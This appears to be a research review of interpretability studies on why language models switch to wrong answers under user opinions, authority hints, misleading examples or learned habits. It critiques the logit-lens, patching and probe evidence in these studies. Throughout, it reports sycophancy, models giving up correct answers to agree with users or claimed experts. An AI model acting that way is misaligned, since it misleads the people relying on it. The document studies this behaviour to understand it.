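Trajectories show when the wrong letter becomes readable, but not which internal change causes it. To test for causes, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. They put the vector from one "critical layer" of the plain run into the opinion run, then did the reverse. Llama's agreement with the user fell by 36% when the opinion run received the plain vector, and rose to 47% when the plain run received the opinion vector. They concluded that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

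The critical layer was the last of Llama's 32 layers. After it, the model only normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, so replacing the vector at the answer position replaces the output. The results look like the effect of such a replacement. The 47% is close to the rate at which Llama agreed with users who stated a level of expertise. If the drop of 36% means percentage points, agreement fell to about 11%. A model that is right on two-thirds of the questions, with its errors spread evenly, would pick a randomly chosen wrong letter about that often with no user opinion in the prompt. The experiment confirms that the last layer's vector determines the answer, which is true of every transformer, but doesn't show where the opinion took effect.

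Wang and colleagues read the lens at the answer position but don't state which positions they patched. This matters little for a swap after the last layer. No attention heads remain to carry information between positions, so only the answer position can affect the reply, and the large effect implies that they patched that position. If "layer 32" instead means the vector that enters the last layer, one layer of attention remains and the objection is slightly weaker.

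The choice of layer is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Wang and colleagues define the critical layer as the one where the KL divergence between the two prompts peaks, and identify it as layer 32. Elsewhere they put the peak for the same model near layer 23. In their comparison of first-person and third-person opinions, the divergence is negligible until about layer 24 and highest at the end, so layer 23 may be where the curve starts to rise. They interpret the gap between layers 19 and 23 as two stages, first a shift in preference and then a deeper change in representation, but a delay between these two measures is weak evidence for two stages.

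A patch is more informative if researchers repeat it at every layer. Kumarappan and Mujoo did this with Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompt applied stronger pressure than a single opinion by including responses in which three other language models argued for the same wrong answer. This pressure lowered the average probability of the correct letter by 0.764. Patching in the vector from the run without pressure restored nothing at layers 10 to 12, 0.289 at layer 14 and 0.668 at layer 16. Patching any layer from 18 up restored 96.8% of the gap. A successful swap at layer 32 could therefore reflect a cause at any layer below it.

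Chen, Ying and colleagues patched only the last token's vector, layer by layer, and added a control that separates the effect of the user's opinion from the effect of a change in the answer letter. Suppose the correct answer is helium, which the plain prompt lists as D. In the opinion run, the user says the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model answers B. In the control run, nobody states an opinion, but helium and hydrogen swap labels, and the model correctly answers B. The output therefore changes from D to B in both runs.

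When the researchers put vectors from the plain run into the relabelled run, almost nothing happened before layer 17, and then the old answer returned abruptly. This suggests that Llama starts selecting a letter at about layer 17. In the opinion run, patching began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12, so the opinion was already affecting the vector at the answer position several layers before the lens showed any difference between the letters. It was in a form that later layers could use but that the unembedding matrix didn't translate into a letter. Patching below layer 12 had no effect, but the opinion was still in the vectors at earlier positions, and heads in higher layers could fetch it from there.

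This timing makes prevention plausible, because the user's preference is already present when Llama picks a letter and can influence the choice. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a compatible mechanism for persuasive prompts, in which certain attention heads copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasion changes which option that is.

Other kinds of pressure may work differently. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that a largely different set of heads mattered when the model had already answered correctly and the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"). Several of these heads encoded the model's original answer, which suggests that they suppress it. In such a conversation, a correct answer could well be present inside the model and then be overridden.

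### Whether the status of the source matters

Wang and colleagues also had users who stated a wrong opinion claim to be beginners, intermediates or experts in the subject, for instance a researcher who regularly contributes to the field. Wang and colleagues report that the claimed level of expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model, and conclude that sycophancy is "opinion-driven, not authority-driven".

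Their own results are less uniform than this. Pythia agreed with beginners 51.3% of the time and with experts 58.5%, a difference of 7.2 points, while Qwen's rates differed by 4.5 points. The effect was larger when the expert was not the user. In a third-person version ("A professor of computer science... and they believe..."), agreement was lower overall, but all four instruction-tuned models followed experts more than beginners. The rate rose from 23.9% to 35.3% for Llama, from 23.5% to 34.1% for Qwen, by 9 points for OLMoE and by 6 for Mistral. The three models without instruction tuning showed no consistent increase.

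To explain the small effect in the first person, Wang and colleagues compared Llama's average layer-32 vectors for the different prompts. The averages for the three levels of expertise pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical direction. The average for an opinion without stated expertise pointed in nearly the opposite direction, with similarities around −0.95 to −1.00. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't encode expertise. However, subtracting the overall mean, as the standard projection method in their plots does, can produce this pattern by itself. If three groups lie at 9, 10 and 11 on a line and the fourth at 30, subtracting the mean of 15 gives −6, −5, −4 and 15. The first three now point in the opposite direction from the fourth, although they still differ from each other. The similarities show that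 adding a self-description changes the vector more than changing the level of expertise does, but the vector could still encode the level.

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found a much stronger effect of status. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from US medical licensing exams and added a line endorsing a wrong answer after the options, such as "Hint: A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." Other versions attributed the same answer to a chief medical resident, a third-year medical student or a first-year student. The physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma. The effect weakened with each step down the hierarchy, and the first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

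The size of these drops is uncertain. Joswin and colleagues say they measured accuracy on questions that the model answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%, but they report a baseline of roughly 60%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the order of the four sources.

Joswin and colleagues offer three reasons why their result differs from that of Wang and colleagues. They say that Wang and colleagues described users' skills rather than recognised positions in an institution, paired experts with unrelated subjects, and let users make claims about themselves, which a model might discount. The second reason is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues inserted "the MMLU subject" into each description, which probably means the subject of the question. Their third-person results support the third reason. Joswin and colleagues also differed in putting the hint after the question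 and using only medical questions, so comparing the studies can't show which difference matters most.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that models were more sycophantic towards users with medical roles. When the pressure lasted several turns, the odds of sycophancy were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, 2.19 times for medical students and 1.23 times for nurses. The effect didn't simply increase with clinical experience, since it was larger for students than for nurses. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that misleading endorsements lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on medical questions more as the endorser's expertise increased. By contrast, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found that a bare statement of the wrong answer succeeded more often in single-turn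 tests (57.9%) than an appeal to authority (45.1%).

The newest models are also sensitive to the source of a claim. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 with wrong claims about exam questions. The models followed a claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user believed it. The user still had more influence than a neutral third party. When the prompt gave the percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, the models followed sources with higher percentages more often. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which suggests that the models treat the opinion as evidence more than they try to please the person.

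The claim that expertise hardly matters is thus too broad, because it describes only self-declared skill in one prompt format, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. "A user's wrong opinion" covers several conditions, so lens readings from one wording may not carry over to another.

### Whether the correct answer is erased

Joswin and colleagues used the lens to find a "peak layer", the first layer from which, under the physician's hint, the hinted letter's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. It was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen3. They call the peak layer late, but in Llama it is just past the middle of the stack, where letters first become readable without any hint. They plotted only questions whose answer the hint had flipped, so the hinted letter had to overtake the correct one somewhere, and only the location of the crossing is a finding. That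 location agrees well with the results of Wang and colleagues and of Chen, Ying and colleagues.

Joswin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model's internal state. To test this, they trained probes to predict the correct letter from a layer's vector, using only runs without a hint, and then applied the probes to runs with the hint. The probes still worked almost perfectly on questions where Gemma resisted the hint. On questions where the hint flipped Gemma's answer, their accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the peak layer, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Because a linear and a nonlinear probe both failed this way, the researchers conclude that the answer had not merely moved to another part of the vector.

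Accuracy this far below chance is hard to explain by erasure. If the correct letter had simply been erased, the probe would have been right about a quarter of the time. To be right only 5% of the time, it must have consistently picked some other letter. Joswin and colleagues likewise write that the vector now encodes the hinted answer in the subspace the probe had learned. The probe had probably learned to identify the letter the model was about to output. For questions that a model answers correctly without a hint, this letter and the correct letter are the same, so training on those questions would not have taught the probe to distinguish them.

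Kumarappan and Mujoo report data that support this interpretation. They used the same kind of probe on the final layer under twelve kinds of pressure. In eight of the twelve, the probe's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the share of questions on which Llama had kept its correct answer. For example, when other models' arguments appeared as Llama's own earlier messages, Llama kept its answer on 2.25% of the questions and the probe was right on 1.5%. In the other four conditions, the probe's accuracy was 5 to 21 points below the share Llama had kept. They call below-chance accuracy "substitution", which is a better term than "erasure".

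A probe that outputs a single letter can't show whether a hint toward the wrong letter, B, only added support for B or also removed support for the correct letter, C, because the output is B either way. A nonlinear probe doesn't help, because it was trained on the same runs without hints. A better test would train a new probe on runs where the hint succeeded, to predict which of the three letters the hint did *not* name is correct. Accuracy well above one in three would mean that the correct answer was still recoverable. One result does suggest that the correct answer loses support. When Kumarappan and Mujoo subtracted the average effect of the pressure at layer 25, the wrong letter's probability fell by 32.5 points, but the correct letter's rose by only 10.5.

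For each flipped question, Joswin and colleagues also took the difference between the peak-layer vectors with and without the physician's hint, and added it to the vector from the run without a hint. This changed 63–82% of the answers to the hinted letter, whereas the average difference over all questions did no better than a random vector. Adding a question's own difference reproduces the vector from the run with the hint, so this experiment is ordinary activation patching. It shows that most of the hint's effect had reached the answer position by that layer. The hints named different letters, so the parts of the vectors that favour particular letters tend to cancel out in the average. The average vector's failure therefore doesn't rule out a general signal to trust the source.

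The model's written reasoning gives another reason to doubt that the hint erases knowledge. In one example, Gemma had to predict the urine values of a diabetic patient who had gone three days without insulin. Without a hint, it correctly worked out how acidity, bicarbonate, ammonium and potassium would change, and chose the matching option, A. With a physician's hint for C, it wrote the same correct physiology, including low bicarbonate, but chose C, which lists high bicarbonate. It still had the medical knowledge and went wrong only in choosing the letter. In another example, the reasoning itself changed. Qwen correctly linked a caramel-like smell to maple syrup urine disease without a hint, but attributed the smell to phenylketonuria when a physician suggested the treatment for that disease. These selected examples show that a model can change its letter without losing the knowledge, but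 they don't reveal what a particular layer held when the model had to answer at once, because a model that writes out its reasoning computes much of the answer afresh.

### One wrong example among several

A wrong answer can also come from an example in the prompt. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used tasks that a model can't solve from training alone. In one, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to infer which. A prompt might give "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8", "7 ? 2 = 5" and "9 ? 4 = 13", and then ask for 6 ? 3. The third example fits subtraction and the others fit addition. Without examples, the four Qwen and Llama models tested were right 32–42% of the time, close to guessing among three operators. The models have no stored answer here, so any conflict is between two answers that come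 from the prompt.

One wrong example was often enough to make the models answer wrongly. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average over two tasks, and by 58 points in the worst case. When the wrong example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, 81% of the new answers matched the example's operator. We would expect about 50% if the model had chosen between the two wrong operators at random.

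For the layer readings, Jiao and colleagues changed the last question to ask directly for the name of the operation. They recorded the lens probabilities of the correct and wrong names, calculated over the whole vocabulary. The table shows six of the 15 layers they plotted, counting down from the latest.

| Layer | Correct name, all examples right | Correct name, one example wrong | Wrong name, one example wrong |
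|---|---|---|---|
| Latest plotted | 0.532 | 0.393 | 0.221 |
| 2 below | 0.230 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 4 below | 0.624 | 0.517 | 0.297 |
| 6 below | 0.485 | 0.371 | 0.193 |
| 8 below | 0.232 | 0.154 | 0.126 |
| 10 below | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

With one wrong example, the probabilities of both names rise together, and the correct name stays ahead on average wherever either has a noticeable probability. As with the opinion prompts, the average doesn't show what happens on a single question. Averages of 0.393 and 0.221 could mean that the model is undecided on every prompt, or that it is confident in the correct rule on most prompts and in the wrong one on the rest.

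The dip near the top of the table shows why matched prompts are necessary. The correct rule's probability falls from 0.624 to 0.230 even when all the examples are right, so at least part of the dip in the third column, where it falls from 0.517 to 0.051 before recovering, is unrelated to the conflict. Without that comparison, it looks as if late layers suppress the correct rule.

Jiao and colleagues found that linear probes detected both rules much earlier than the lens did, most clearly in roughly layers 5 to 20. In the early layers, the lens gave both names a probability close to zero. They propose that the models first encode the conflicting rules and then resolve the conflict in late layers, and they identify attention heads for each phase.

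The delay is real, but the two methods measure different things. Each probe learned to detect whether *any* example in the prompt used a given operator, and in some of its training prompts only one example in four did. When a probe detects subtraction in a middle layer, the vector contains a trace of the subtraction example, but subtraction may not be a candidate for the model's answer. The lens instead measures how close the model is to writing "minus". A model that represented the odd example but correctly ignored it could produce the same early probe result.

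The readings also come from a different task than the errors they are meant to explain. When Jiao and colleagues measured accuracy, the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a number. For the lens and the probes, the models had to name the operator immediately from a list of three. An error in the first task could arise while the model writes its reasoning, which these readings don't cover.

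## Readings when a learned habit beats the prompt

A learned habit can also override the answer the prompt supports, so the model may contradict the document it is supposed to use, write a word the user told it to avoid, or ignore the result of its own computation. In most published readings, the habitual answer pulls ahead only near the final layer. One might expect it to lead in the early layers and the prompted answer to catch up, because the habit exists before the model reads the prompt.

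### How often models keep their stored answer

A model may accept or reject the same false statement depending on how the conversation is set up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each question came with one sentence that gave a wrong answer. When this sentence simply preceded the question, four models repeated the wrong answer at least 94% of the time, whether the fact was obscure or famous. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, did so for 72% of the most famous facts.

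Most of the models kept their stored answers more often if they had given them earlier in the conversation. After giving its answer, GPT-5.5 accepted the wrong sentence for 71% of the most famous facts and 95% of the most obscure ones, while DeepSeek V3 accepted it for 43% and 64%. When the message containing the wrong sentence also included a reminder of GPT-5.5's answer, the model still accepted the sentence 98% of the time.

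Explicit instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models repeated its wrong answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated it 6–12% of the time, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. So giving a stored answer instead of the document's is not always an error, because the user may have told the model to use its own knowledge.

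The way researchers write the false passage probably matters too. *Three Regimes* uses this to explain why Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Longpre's group replaced a name in an existing passage, which can leave the rest of the text pointing to the original person. Xie's group used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, report a similar gap within one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which kept its stored answer on 37 of 120 questions with replaced names but on only 43 of 779 questions from another dataset. The questions also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writing.

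Layer-by-layer studies often select questions on which the model gave its memorized answer instead of the document's. If a model follows the document 95% of the time, those questions are exceptions, and the way their predictions change across layers may not be typical of conflicts between documents and memory.

### A document's answer that leads and then loses

Ma and colleagues examined 500 knowledge conflicts from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia articles. On 282 of them (56%), the correct answer ranked first in the logit lens at some layer but was not the model's output. In 154 of these cases, it ranked first somewhere in the middle layers and fell behind later, and in 128 it ranked first until the last layer. They call this "parametric suppression" because they think knowledge stored in the model's parameters suppresses the document's answer.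 They conclude that the models often have the right answer but fail to give it.

The main example is a question about the number of episodes in season 5 of a television series. The middle layers strongly favoured the correct answer, 111, but the model answered 5. It may have copied the 5 from the question rather than recalled a memorised fact. Asking the same question without the document would show whether 5 is the model's stored answer.

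Ma and colleagues did not count how often wrong candidates also led at some layer, a control that any search over layers needs. Luck is a smaller problem here than with option letters, because the correct answer had to outrank the whole vocabulary, not just three other letters. A more serious problem is that many names and numbers in the document may lead at some layer because attention heads copy them. For example, the passage about the right to buy scheme might give 1980 as the scheme's start and 1985 as the date of a later reform. If 1985 led at some layer almost as often as 1980, the readings would show that the model had picked up dates from the document, but not that it had worked out which one answers the question. Without that comparison, we can't take 56% as the share of errors in which the model had found the right answer.

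*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to measure how often a leading token loses in ordinary Wikipedia text, where there is no such conflict. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, the first layer mostly favoured very common words, and about 80% of these early guesses differed from the final prediction. The share fell in higher layers, so a lead in a middle layer is better evidence of the final prediction than a lead in the first. But even a late lead can be a default. When Pythia classified the sentiment of sentences, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

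*In-Context Fixation* (2026) includes this kind of control for the opposite case, in which misleading labels in the prompt's examples override the correct answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer led in nearly every case at layers 9 to 11, with or without the misleading labels. By layer 14, it led in none of the cases with misleading labels and in only 49% of the cases without them. About half of the leads therefore disappeared even in the control condition. Ma and colleagues' 282 cases may include many such ordinary losses.

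### The feed-forward explanation and its correction

According to Ma and colleagues, attention heads bring the document's answer to the position where the model replies, and some feed-forward layers then overwrite it with memorised facts. They base this on earlier work that treats feed-forward layers as a memory, in which a pattern in the incoming vector makes the layer output an associated fact.

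Their correction method, CoRect, doesn't require the right answer as input. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instructions, then calculates how much the full prompt raises each token's log-probability in the lens, averaged over the last few layers. Among the tokens that gain most, it favors those that occur in the document and receive attention from the last layer. The top-ranked token becomes the target, t.

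CoRect then looks for feed-forward layers that lower the target's score. If u is a layer's feed-forward output and w is the target's row in the unembedding matrix, it flags the layer when u·w is negative and replaces u with

u − (u·w / ‖w‖²) w.

CoRect removes the part of a layer's update u that points against the target. In the toy model, the layer that erased answer A added (−2, 1, 0). CoRect changes this update to (0, 1, 0), and the stream ends at (2, 2, 0), a tie between A and B. In the outcompeted case, the layer added (0, 3, 0), which doesn't lower A's score, so CoRect would leave the update unchanged and B would still win.

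CoRect raised the share of exactly correct answers for all four models. Averaged over six question-answering datasets, the share rose from 66.9% to 73.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 63.1% to 68.5% for Llama 3 8B, from 47.3% to 59.0% for Mistral 7B and from 40.1% to 53.5% for Llama 2 13B. CoRect also did better than simply outputting the target token, which produced mistakes such as "Ciff Richard".

These gains are weak evidence for suppression, because the method raises the target's score whether or not anything suppressed it. If a layer lowers every token's logit by 2, no probabilities change, but CoRect still flags the layer and adds about 2 back to the target. Leaving normalisation aside, this makes the target 7.4 times as probable relative to tokens whose scores stay the same. A good control would give the target an equally large boost in layers that CoRect had not flagged. If accuracy improved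 as much, the gains would come from choosing a good target and promoting it.

Context-aware decoding, which changes only the final output, does about as well as CoRect in some of the hardest conflicts. It compares the output probabilities with and without the document and exaggerates the difference. On NQ-Swap, which replaces the correct names in documents with others, it reached 79.4% for Qwen and 80.1% for Llama 3, against 80.2% and 79.3% for CoRect. CoRect was clearly better for Mistral (70.4% against 65.7%) and had the higher average over all six datasets for every model. CoRect is useful, but its success doesn't establish that feed-forward layers overwrite the document's answer.

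Ma and colleagues also checked the flagged layers with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of the question and restored the original vector at one layer at a time. CoRect had flagged over 70% of the layers where restoring the vector made the target less probable. However, the test restored the whole residual stream at the subject's position, so it can't separate the effects of feed-forward layers from those of attention heads.

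### Words the model should avoid

An instruction not to use a word conflicts with the model's learned habit when that word is the most natural answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Each question had a plain version and a version with an instruction not to use that word. Rana measured the strength of the habit as the word's probability under the plain prompt. When told not to use the word, the model still used it in 5% of responses if that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% if it was 0.8 or more.

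In layers 0 to 21 of the model's 28, the word's probability was close to zero with and without the instruction, both in prompts where the model later obeyed and in those where it failed. Between layers 22 and 27, the successes and failures separated, but only with the instruction. For strong habits, the word's probability without the instruction ended at 0.93 in the successes and 0.94 in the failures. With the instruction, it ended at 0.22 in the successes and 0.86 in the failures.

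When the model successfully avoided the forbidden word, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell as the instruction overrode the habit. This curve looks more like an override than the one for failures, where the probability kept rising to the end. Nothing in these curves suggests that a permitted answer led first and was then overridden, but Rana tracked only the forbidden word and could have missed another word that did.

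Some of this separation follows from how Rana sorted the prompts. A prompt counted as a failure when the forbidden word was the model's top choice at the end, so that word's final probability had to be high. Only where the curves separate is informative, and the lens could hardly have shown a difference earlier, when all the readings were near zero.

Activation patching gives better evidence about timing. Rana ran prompts with the instruction and replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from the plain prompt. In the successes, replacing it at layer 24 or 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07, compared with 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last, so replacing its vector always restores the plain prompt's output. The small effect at layer 25 means that the last two layers could still read the instruction from earlier positions and apply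 most of the suppression.

In the failures, the same replacement *lowered* the word's probability by up to 0.15. The instruction had made the forbidden word more likely in these cases, presumably by mentioning it. This doesn't hold for failures in general, because the patching sample drew equally on weak and strong habits. Among strong habits, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.19 in the failures and 0.90 in the successes.

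Rana also compared failures with successes, which the study of document conflicts did not do. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this pattern is a poor explanation for the failures. The instruction raised the word's probability more often in failures (27%) than in successes (13%). Rana added these base rates in a second version of the paper, after rerunning every experiment to correct errors in the first version, which had applied the final normalisation twice in the last lens reading.

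Feed-forward layers raised the habitual word's logit, as Ma and colleagues' account would predict. For strong habits under the instruction, the last feed-forward layer added 12.4 to the logit in the failures and 9.7 in the successes. Attention lowered it by 0.8 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. These figures don't subtract a competing word's logit, so some of the 2.7-point feed-forward difference could come from a shift that affects many words.

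### A correct count and a default answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word. This task involves no conflicting document or instruction, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B chose the three numbers about equally often.

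Linear probes still recovered the correct count in most layers. At the word's last token, their accuracy was above 80%, even though none of the test words were in the probes' training data. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen stayed below 80%. The probes also worked when the model gave a wrong answer. Much of the information was therefore in the model, but some of it either did not reach the answer position or was there in a form the model did not use.

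Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers and tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. This gap widened mainly in the final layers. In Qwen, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads 9 and its feed-forward part 8. In Llama, nearly all of the widening came from the feed-forward part of the last layer, which added about 7.5 points. Instruction-tuned versions and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed similar patterns.

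The paper describes this as active suppression of the correct answer, but the gap between the wrong and correct answers can widen while the correct one becomes more probable. If "1" rises from 0.01 to 0.50 and the correct "2" rises from 0.01 to 0.20, the gap grows by 30 percentage points although nothing has suppressed "2". The late components in Qwen may just add support for "1" whatever the word. One could test this on words in which the letter does occur once. If the last layers raised "1" by the same amount there, they would be supplying a default answer rather than counteracting the correct count.

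Llama has no clear habit that would explain its errors. A model that guesses among three numbers will always have a positive gap on the questions it gets wrong, because it must have given its chosen answer a higher probability than the correct one. Selecting only errors can therefore make random variation look like suppression. The probes give good evidence that these models encoded the count, but the lens readings don't show that the models were ever about to give the correct answer.

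### Two facts learned in training

In all these cases, the habit competes with something in the prompt or with a computation based on it. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) instead trained models on two contradictory facts, so both competing answers were learned. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They further trained GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on these texts, and trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory biographies.

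The prompt stopped just before the name of the university or company. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of the lens readings fell at the same rate in both copies until layer 40. It then kept falling towards 0 in the copy without contradictions but rose towards 1 in the other. The other models showed a similar pattern. Pham and colleagues infer that a model settles on one prediction early and that the conflicting fact enters only in the last layers.

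Entropy doesn't show which answer a model had committed to, or whether that answer was one of the two universities. Training also partly explains the late rise in entropy. A model that sees two answers equally often in training should give each a probability of about one half, which corresponds to an entropy of 1 bit. GPT2-XL came fairly close, with average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Its late uncertainty could therefore be an accurate reflection of its training data that the lens can read only in the last layers, rather than a conflict that starts there.

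Both facts remained available. Across five wordings of the prompt, GPT2-XL gave each of the two answers at least once for 49% of the people, and the other models did so for 65–69%. For each prompt, Pham and colleagues also took the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the losing answer and multiplied their outputs by five. That answer then won in 84–99% of cases, depending on the model. For facts about real people and events, which also appeared in the models' original training data, it won in 48–78% of cases.

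These experiments changed only attention heads, so they can't test whether feed-forward layers matter as much as Ma and colleagues believe. But they show that an answer can still be present inside the model when the model outputs a different one. When the model favors two facts almost equally, a change of wording may be enough to determine which one it outputs.

### What the late timing leaves open

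The layer at which one answer overtakes another depends only on their running totals. When the habitual answer takes the lead late, that doesn't show the habit is strong enough to override an established answer. In the story where the Australian parliament has moved to Sydney, suppose Sydney's raw score is 1 higher than Canberra's before the last layer, which then adds 1.2 to Canberra. Canberra finishes 0.2 ahead, but it would have overtaken Sydney at the same layer if the last layer had added 12. The earlier layers might have given Sydney 1 and Canberra nothing, or Sydney 21 and Canberra 20. In the second case, most of Canberra's support came from the earlier layers, before it took the lead.

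Rana found this separation of strength and timing in a real model. The forbidden word became readable in the same late layers whether the habit was weak or strong, although strong habits led to about eight times as many violations. The word's probability under the plain prompt indicated the habit's strength much better than the layer at which the word became readable.

The timing also doesn't show where the model chose between the two sources. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) distinguishes an internal state that already contains material for the answer from one that only guides later layers towards it. For instance, a middle layer could represent the decision to trust memory over the document before any layer had retrieved "Canberra". The lens would show no sign of the decision at that point, and the later retrieval would look like a sudden override.

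An experiment by Yu and colleagues fits this possibility. They compared a model's vectors for passages that agreed with its stored answer and passages that contradicted it, and found the main direction in which the differences varied. They then pushed the vector at the end of a conflicting prompt along that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, a push towards the stored answer had almost no effect in the early layers, but shifted the preference by 0.31 in the middle layers and 0.41 in the late ones, measured as a difference in length-adjusted log-probability. An intervention well before the last layers could thus influence the choice between the stored answer and the one in the prompt.

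Different quantities worked best for predicting the choice and for changing it. On the questions with replaced names, the overall size of the difference between the two vectors predicted which source Llama would follow with an AUC of 0.96, while the position along the main direction reached only 0.59. Yet pushing along that direction changed the model's preference with less disruption to its other answers than the alternatives tested. A late rise in the lens may likewise predict the output very well without showing which earlier step led the model to give the stored answer.

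## Which attention heads and feed-forward layers change the answer

A layer trajectory can show that Sydney overtakes Canberra at layer 28, but that layer may contain dozens of attention heads and thousands of feed-forward neurons. Head attribution divides the change in score among these components. Using this method, researchers first found several heads that appeared to help the model keep a stored fact despite a false statement in the prompt. Later work suggests that at least some of these heads do something more general, which changes how we should interpret a late reversal.

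### Head attribution step by step

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Warsaw is the stored answer and London the prompted one. To find out which answer a head favours, they proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record the head's output at the last position, before the layer combines its heads. In GPT-2 small, this is a list of 64 numbers.
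2. Multiply it by the head's own block of the attention layer's output matrix. The result is a vector as long as the residual stream, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small.
3. Multiply this vector by the unembedding rows for Warsaw and London, which gives the head's contribution to each logit.
4. Subtract one contribution from the other, and average over many prompts.

Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so the method gives 384 numbers. For a feed-forward layer, the calculation starts at step 3, because its output already has the right length.

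Because the score is a difference, it doesn't show whether a head raises one answer or lowers the other. A head that adds 1.5 to Warsaw and 0.2 to London scores 1.3 in favour of Warsaw, and so does a head that adds nothing to Warsaw and takes 1.3 away from London. Only the first head supplies the stored answer, Warsaw. To tell the two heads apart, we have to look at each head's contributions to Warsaw and London separately.

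### What direct effects leave out

These steps give the head's direct effect, which excludes what the head does through later layers. This measure can also overstate a head's importance, because removing a head with a large direct effect sometimes changes little.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they replace the head's output. The rest of the model made up for the other 0.3, which they call self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. For some heads, the direct effect (0.5 in this example) had no clear correlation with the effect of replacement (0.2).

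Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If S is the factor the model divides by before the replacement and S′ the factor afterwards, then for a head whose output no later component reads,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, which raises S/S′ above 1 and amplifies everything that remains. With S/S′ = 1.02, an original logit of 15 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. The same calculation applies to the gap between two answers' logits, with the original gap in place of the original logit. If the gap is 1, it changes by 0.02 − 0.51 = −0.49, almost the full direct effect. Comparing two closely matched answers therefore avoids most of the rescaling effect, but not the compensation by later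 heads and feed-forward layers, which Rushing and Nanda estimate to be larger.

### "Memory heads" and "in-context heads"

Yu and colleagues used head attribution to find candidate heads in Pythia-1.4B, then multiplied each candidate's output by different factors to see which heads most influenced the answer. They chose one "memory head" in layer 15 and one "in-context head" in layer 19. Across 62,992 prompts, multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of prompted answers from 26% to 86% and cut the share of stored answers from 43% to 4%.

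A factor of 0 would have removed the head's contribution, whereas −0.7 makes the head suppress the answer it previously promoted. The experiment shows that this head can control the choice, but not that it normally does. Strengthening the memory head worked much less well, raising the share of stored answers only to about 50%.

The name "memory head" is also too broad. When Yu and colleagues decoded the directions in which the head writes most strongly, they found mainly geographical words. They applied the same factors, without retuning them, to CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about many subjects. The model gave fewer stored answers, fewer prompted answers, and more answers that were neither.

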